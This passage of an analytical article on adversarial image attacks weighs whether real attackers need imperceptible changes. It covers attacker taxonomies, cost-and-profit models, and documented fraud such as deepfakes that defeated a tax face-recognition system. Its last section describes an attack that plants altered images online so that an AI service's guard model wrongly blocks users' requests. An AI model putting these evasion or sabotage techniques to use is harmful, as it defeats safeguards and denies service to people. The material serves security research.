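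max over δ of L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over λ of L(f(g(w + λ)), y).

g is the generative model, w is the list of numbers from which it generates the picture, δ is the pixel noise and λ is the change to w. Since the training includes both attacks, any wider robustness can't be credited to pixel noise alone. The two unforeseen-attack benchmarks are better evidence for Mangal and colleagues' claim, because they found that networks trained only on pixel noise improved against other changes.

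Most of these figures describe old networks. The leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench now resist ℓ∞ noise far better than the network that failed against colour shifts in 2018, but the early results don't show how accurate these newer models would be under the same shifts. The amount of training data may matter too. Kaufmann and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on pixel noise scored 41.5% and 45.8% against unforeseen attacks with the original pictures, and 51.2% and 51.5% with 50 million generated ones. However, the networks trained with generated pictures also had smaller noise budgets.

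More recent tests also give mixed results. In Fazlija and colleagues' 2025 study, Natural Color Fool fooled a ResNet-50 trained on pixel noise on 92% of photographs. The HSV attack succeeded on only 14%, compared with 89% against an ordinary ResNet-50 in an earlier study. Although the two studies may have used different attack settings, a gap this large suggests that training on noise protected the network against the HSV attack's simple colour shift, but very little against Natural Color Fool's more flexible changes.

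## Whether an attacker needs to stay unseen

Pixel norms, perceptual distances and most studies with people all test whether a change is small or looks natural. Some researchers doubt that a real attacker needs either. Borji argues that the risk of someone noticing and reporting a change doesn't force an attacker to hide it, because nobody can watch every input to a system that runs at scale, and an attacker can wait until no one is looking. A face verification service that handles millions of pictures would defeat its purpose if a person had to check each one. This objection applies to LPIPS as much as to the ℓ∞ norm, because measuring visibility more accurately doesn't help if attackers don't need to stay unseen.

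### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this argument in the most detail in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They count any input as adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, even if it resembles no existing picture. They then classify attackers by whether they can choose the starting picture and by what conditions the result must meet.

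| Class | Chooses the starting picture? | What the result must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | No | Look identical to the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | No | Show the same particular thing | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Yes | Look like a real input | A disguise that has to get past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Yes | Carry a certain kind of content | An advertisement in a spam email |
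| Unconstrained input | Yes | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that looks for copies. Viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use these tricks, and some film a television screen. In the disguise example, guards check that everyone's face is visible but don't know who is banned. The attacker has to look like a real person, but the guards have no original face to compare with the disguise.

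Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it within a pixel-norm budget. These rules best fit the first class, where the attacker has to make indistinguishable changes, and that is the only class for which they could not find a convincing example in a real product or service. They accept that a less visible change often helps, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But an attacker who can't hide the change can still make a larger one, or start from a different picture.

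### Errors without an optimiser

In the simplest attack in their paper, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. With ten random pictures, the attacker would find at least one error 74% of the time on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 39% of the time on an ordinary network of the same kind.

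This attack only works for someone who can choose among pictures. A person who wants to get one particular photograph past a filter can't swap it for another, so Gilmer and colleagues also tried visible changes that keep the content. They tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Altering only background pixels, well away from the digit's strokes, reduced its accuracy to zero. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network and typically took only six tries to cause an error. As with the shifted stripes, a pixel-norm budget large enough to include the background changes would be too large to be usable.

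Goodfellow disagreed with the paper's other authors about the test set attack. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. FGSM finds an error in a single step for most pictures on an undefended network. He recommended weighting accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to be present.

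Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a formula for this. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that no attack affects the robust one, which makes only its usual errors. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

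(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which simplifies to pA = z.

If an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model needs at least 94.05% accuracy to be worth using. Robust training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, so by the same calculation attacks would have to make up more than 8.3% of inputs to justify it. But the network's accuracy under attack was only 45.8%, which raises the break-even share to about 15%. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the share falls to about 0.2%. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust training, but make exceptions for governments, banks and firms whose models many other companies use.

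### A research problem or a threat

One reply is that small changes are worth studying even if no attacker would use them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the original discovery of adversarial images had no security motive, and that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the pixel norm as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder ones. The toy problem is easy to score because a picture very close to a labelled one can safely take the same label. On this view, imperceptibility is useful because it leaves no doubt that the model is wrong.

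The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that a well-known picture of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" poses no real threat, but shows how easy it is to make machine learning models perform badly. Raff and colleagues also defend research on such errors, although they think most companies don't need what it produces. They say the research would matter even without a single real attack, because it concerns what models learn and whether users can trust them.

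Gilmer and colleagues largely agree, and recommend presenting this work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. The remaining disagreement is about whether the toy problem has taught researchers anything general. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought that the best defences only optimised the pixel-norm score and didn't carry over to other attacks. In later benchmarks of unforeseen attacks, some protection did carry over, which makes the toy problem look more useful than it did then.

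Mangal and colleagues' tennis-ball argument justifies studying small shifts as much as pixel noise, and so does treating the subject as a research problem. But researchers who study small changes only as a puzzle can't also make the common argument that deploying the defences would make cars safer.

### What a change costs the attacker

For security, some researchers would measure a change by its cost to the attacker instead of its similarity to the original. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) developed this idea for data in tables, such as bank records. In its example, a fraud detector uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it, and a fraudster starts with $200 sent from an Android phone. It is hard to say whether changing the amount to $201 is imperceptible, and harder still to say whether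 changing the device to an iPhone is. A fraudster who could get $2,000 through would not care whether the change was imperceptible.

Their attacker therefore looks for an input x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where F is the classifier, y is the correct label and c is the cost of turning x into x′, in dollars for example. Unlike a norm, c can charge more for raising a value than for lowering it. Early research on evading classifiers also used costs, but later work largely replaced them with distances after the discovery of adversarial images.

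Kireev and colleagues also account for what the attacker stands to gain. If a successful attack brings in g(x), the profit is g(x) − c(x, x′). An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ will spend up to

ε(x) = g(x) − τ.

A fraudster who wants a profit of at least $50 (τ = $50) would spend up to $150 to get a $200 transaction through, and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 one. Kireev and colleagues found that training with the same attack budget for every input can weaken a model against attackers who target the most valuable inputs.

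Pixels don't have prices in this sense. Someone who holds an image file can change every pixel as cheaply as one. The real costs are computing time, expertise, accounts that a website may block, and the work of making and placing any physical object. None of these depends much on the ℓp norm or LPIPS distance of the change. Visibility matters through the risk of being caught, which Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting from the gain. For images, a simple version of the expected profit would be

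g · s · (1 − q · v) − c,

where s is the chance of fooling the model, q is the chance that a person inspects the picture, and v is the chance that the inspector spots the change and stops the attack.

Suppose a banned picture is worth $100 to the attacker if it stays online. Cropping it costs $1, works half the time and is always obvious to an inspector. An optimised change costs $60, works 90% of the time, and an inspector spots it 10% of the time. If people inspect 20% of pictures, the attacker earns an average of $39 by cropping and $28 with the optimised change. If they inspect 80%, the attacker earns $9 by cropping and $23 with the optimised change. If nobody inspects the pictures, the visibility of the change doesn't affect the attacker's earnings.

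Making a change less visible may also make it less likely to work. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) warns that prominent noise makes an attack easier to detect and stop, but that JPEG compression can erase subtle changes.

The cost c is hard to estimate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers the optimisation cheap and says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature. Once such a tool exists, each further picture should cost very little.

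Researchers often measure how hard an attack is to carry out by the number of queries it sends to the model, but this leaves out human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a contest to disguise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42, the last day. A single person in third place used 608 queries but finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the dates overstate how much work they put in.

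### Who looks at the picture

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four defences against abuse on Facebook, the last of which is a classifier that examines the picture. The earlier ones check whether a script is doing the posting, whether the account is genuine, and whether it behaves like a spammer's. An attacker who sends many test pictures in a short time is likely to fail the first check, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which check was responsible. Other users may also report the picture for what it shows, and an invisible change doesn't prevent this because the banned content remains in plain view.

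Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial images among real phishing pages. In July 2022, a commercial detector that uses image classifiers marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. The researchers saw little resemblance to gradient-based attacks, though they could not rule them out. Their sample also excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have confidently scored it as safe instead of marking it as uncertain.

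Gilmer and colleagues consider an attack in which specially patterned glasses make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone with permission to enter. If a guard is present, a good mask would work better, because it could fool both the guard and the system. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about a printed sticker worn on a hat and meant to defeat face recognition. Anyone who sees the sticker can tell that the wearer is trying to hide.

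The sticker is one of eight cases in their 2025 threat assessment, none of which involved an attacker using imperceptible changes to an image. In the largest fraud, attackers targeted a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. They used deepfakes to make the faces in stolen photographs respond like live people, and obtained $77 million. The attackers had to pass as particular people, but their images did not have to stay close to any original picture.

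Papers on adversarial images often warn that a subtly altered stop sign could make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A subtle change might go unrepaired for longer, which would help the attacker but isn't necessary for the attack.

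**Images that people pass to AI systems.** The best case for staying unseen comes from a more recent paper, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026). It describes an attacker who alters harmless pictures and posts them online. When people include these pictures in requests to an AI service, a guard model (a network that screens requests for unsafe content) wrongly blocks the requests. If the changes were obvious, people would stop sharing the pictures and the attack would fail. The attacker also can't control the text of the requests, so the changes have to work with many different prompts.

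This is a laboratory scenario, not a documented incident, but it is technically plausible. The attack requires full access to the guard model, which anyone can have if its developer publishes the weights, as with Llama-Guard-3-Vision. Raff and colleagues consider robust training most useful in this situation, where attackers can study a copy of the model.

People who find the picture online have usually never seen the original, so the altered version only has to look normal on its own. This puts the attack in Gilmer and colleagues' third class. Bending the image slightly or changing a colour plausibly might work as well as adding faint noise. If a software agent collects pictures from the web without a person looking at them, the attacker may not need to hide the change at all.
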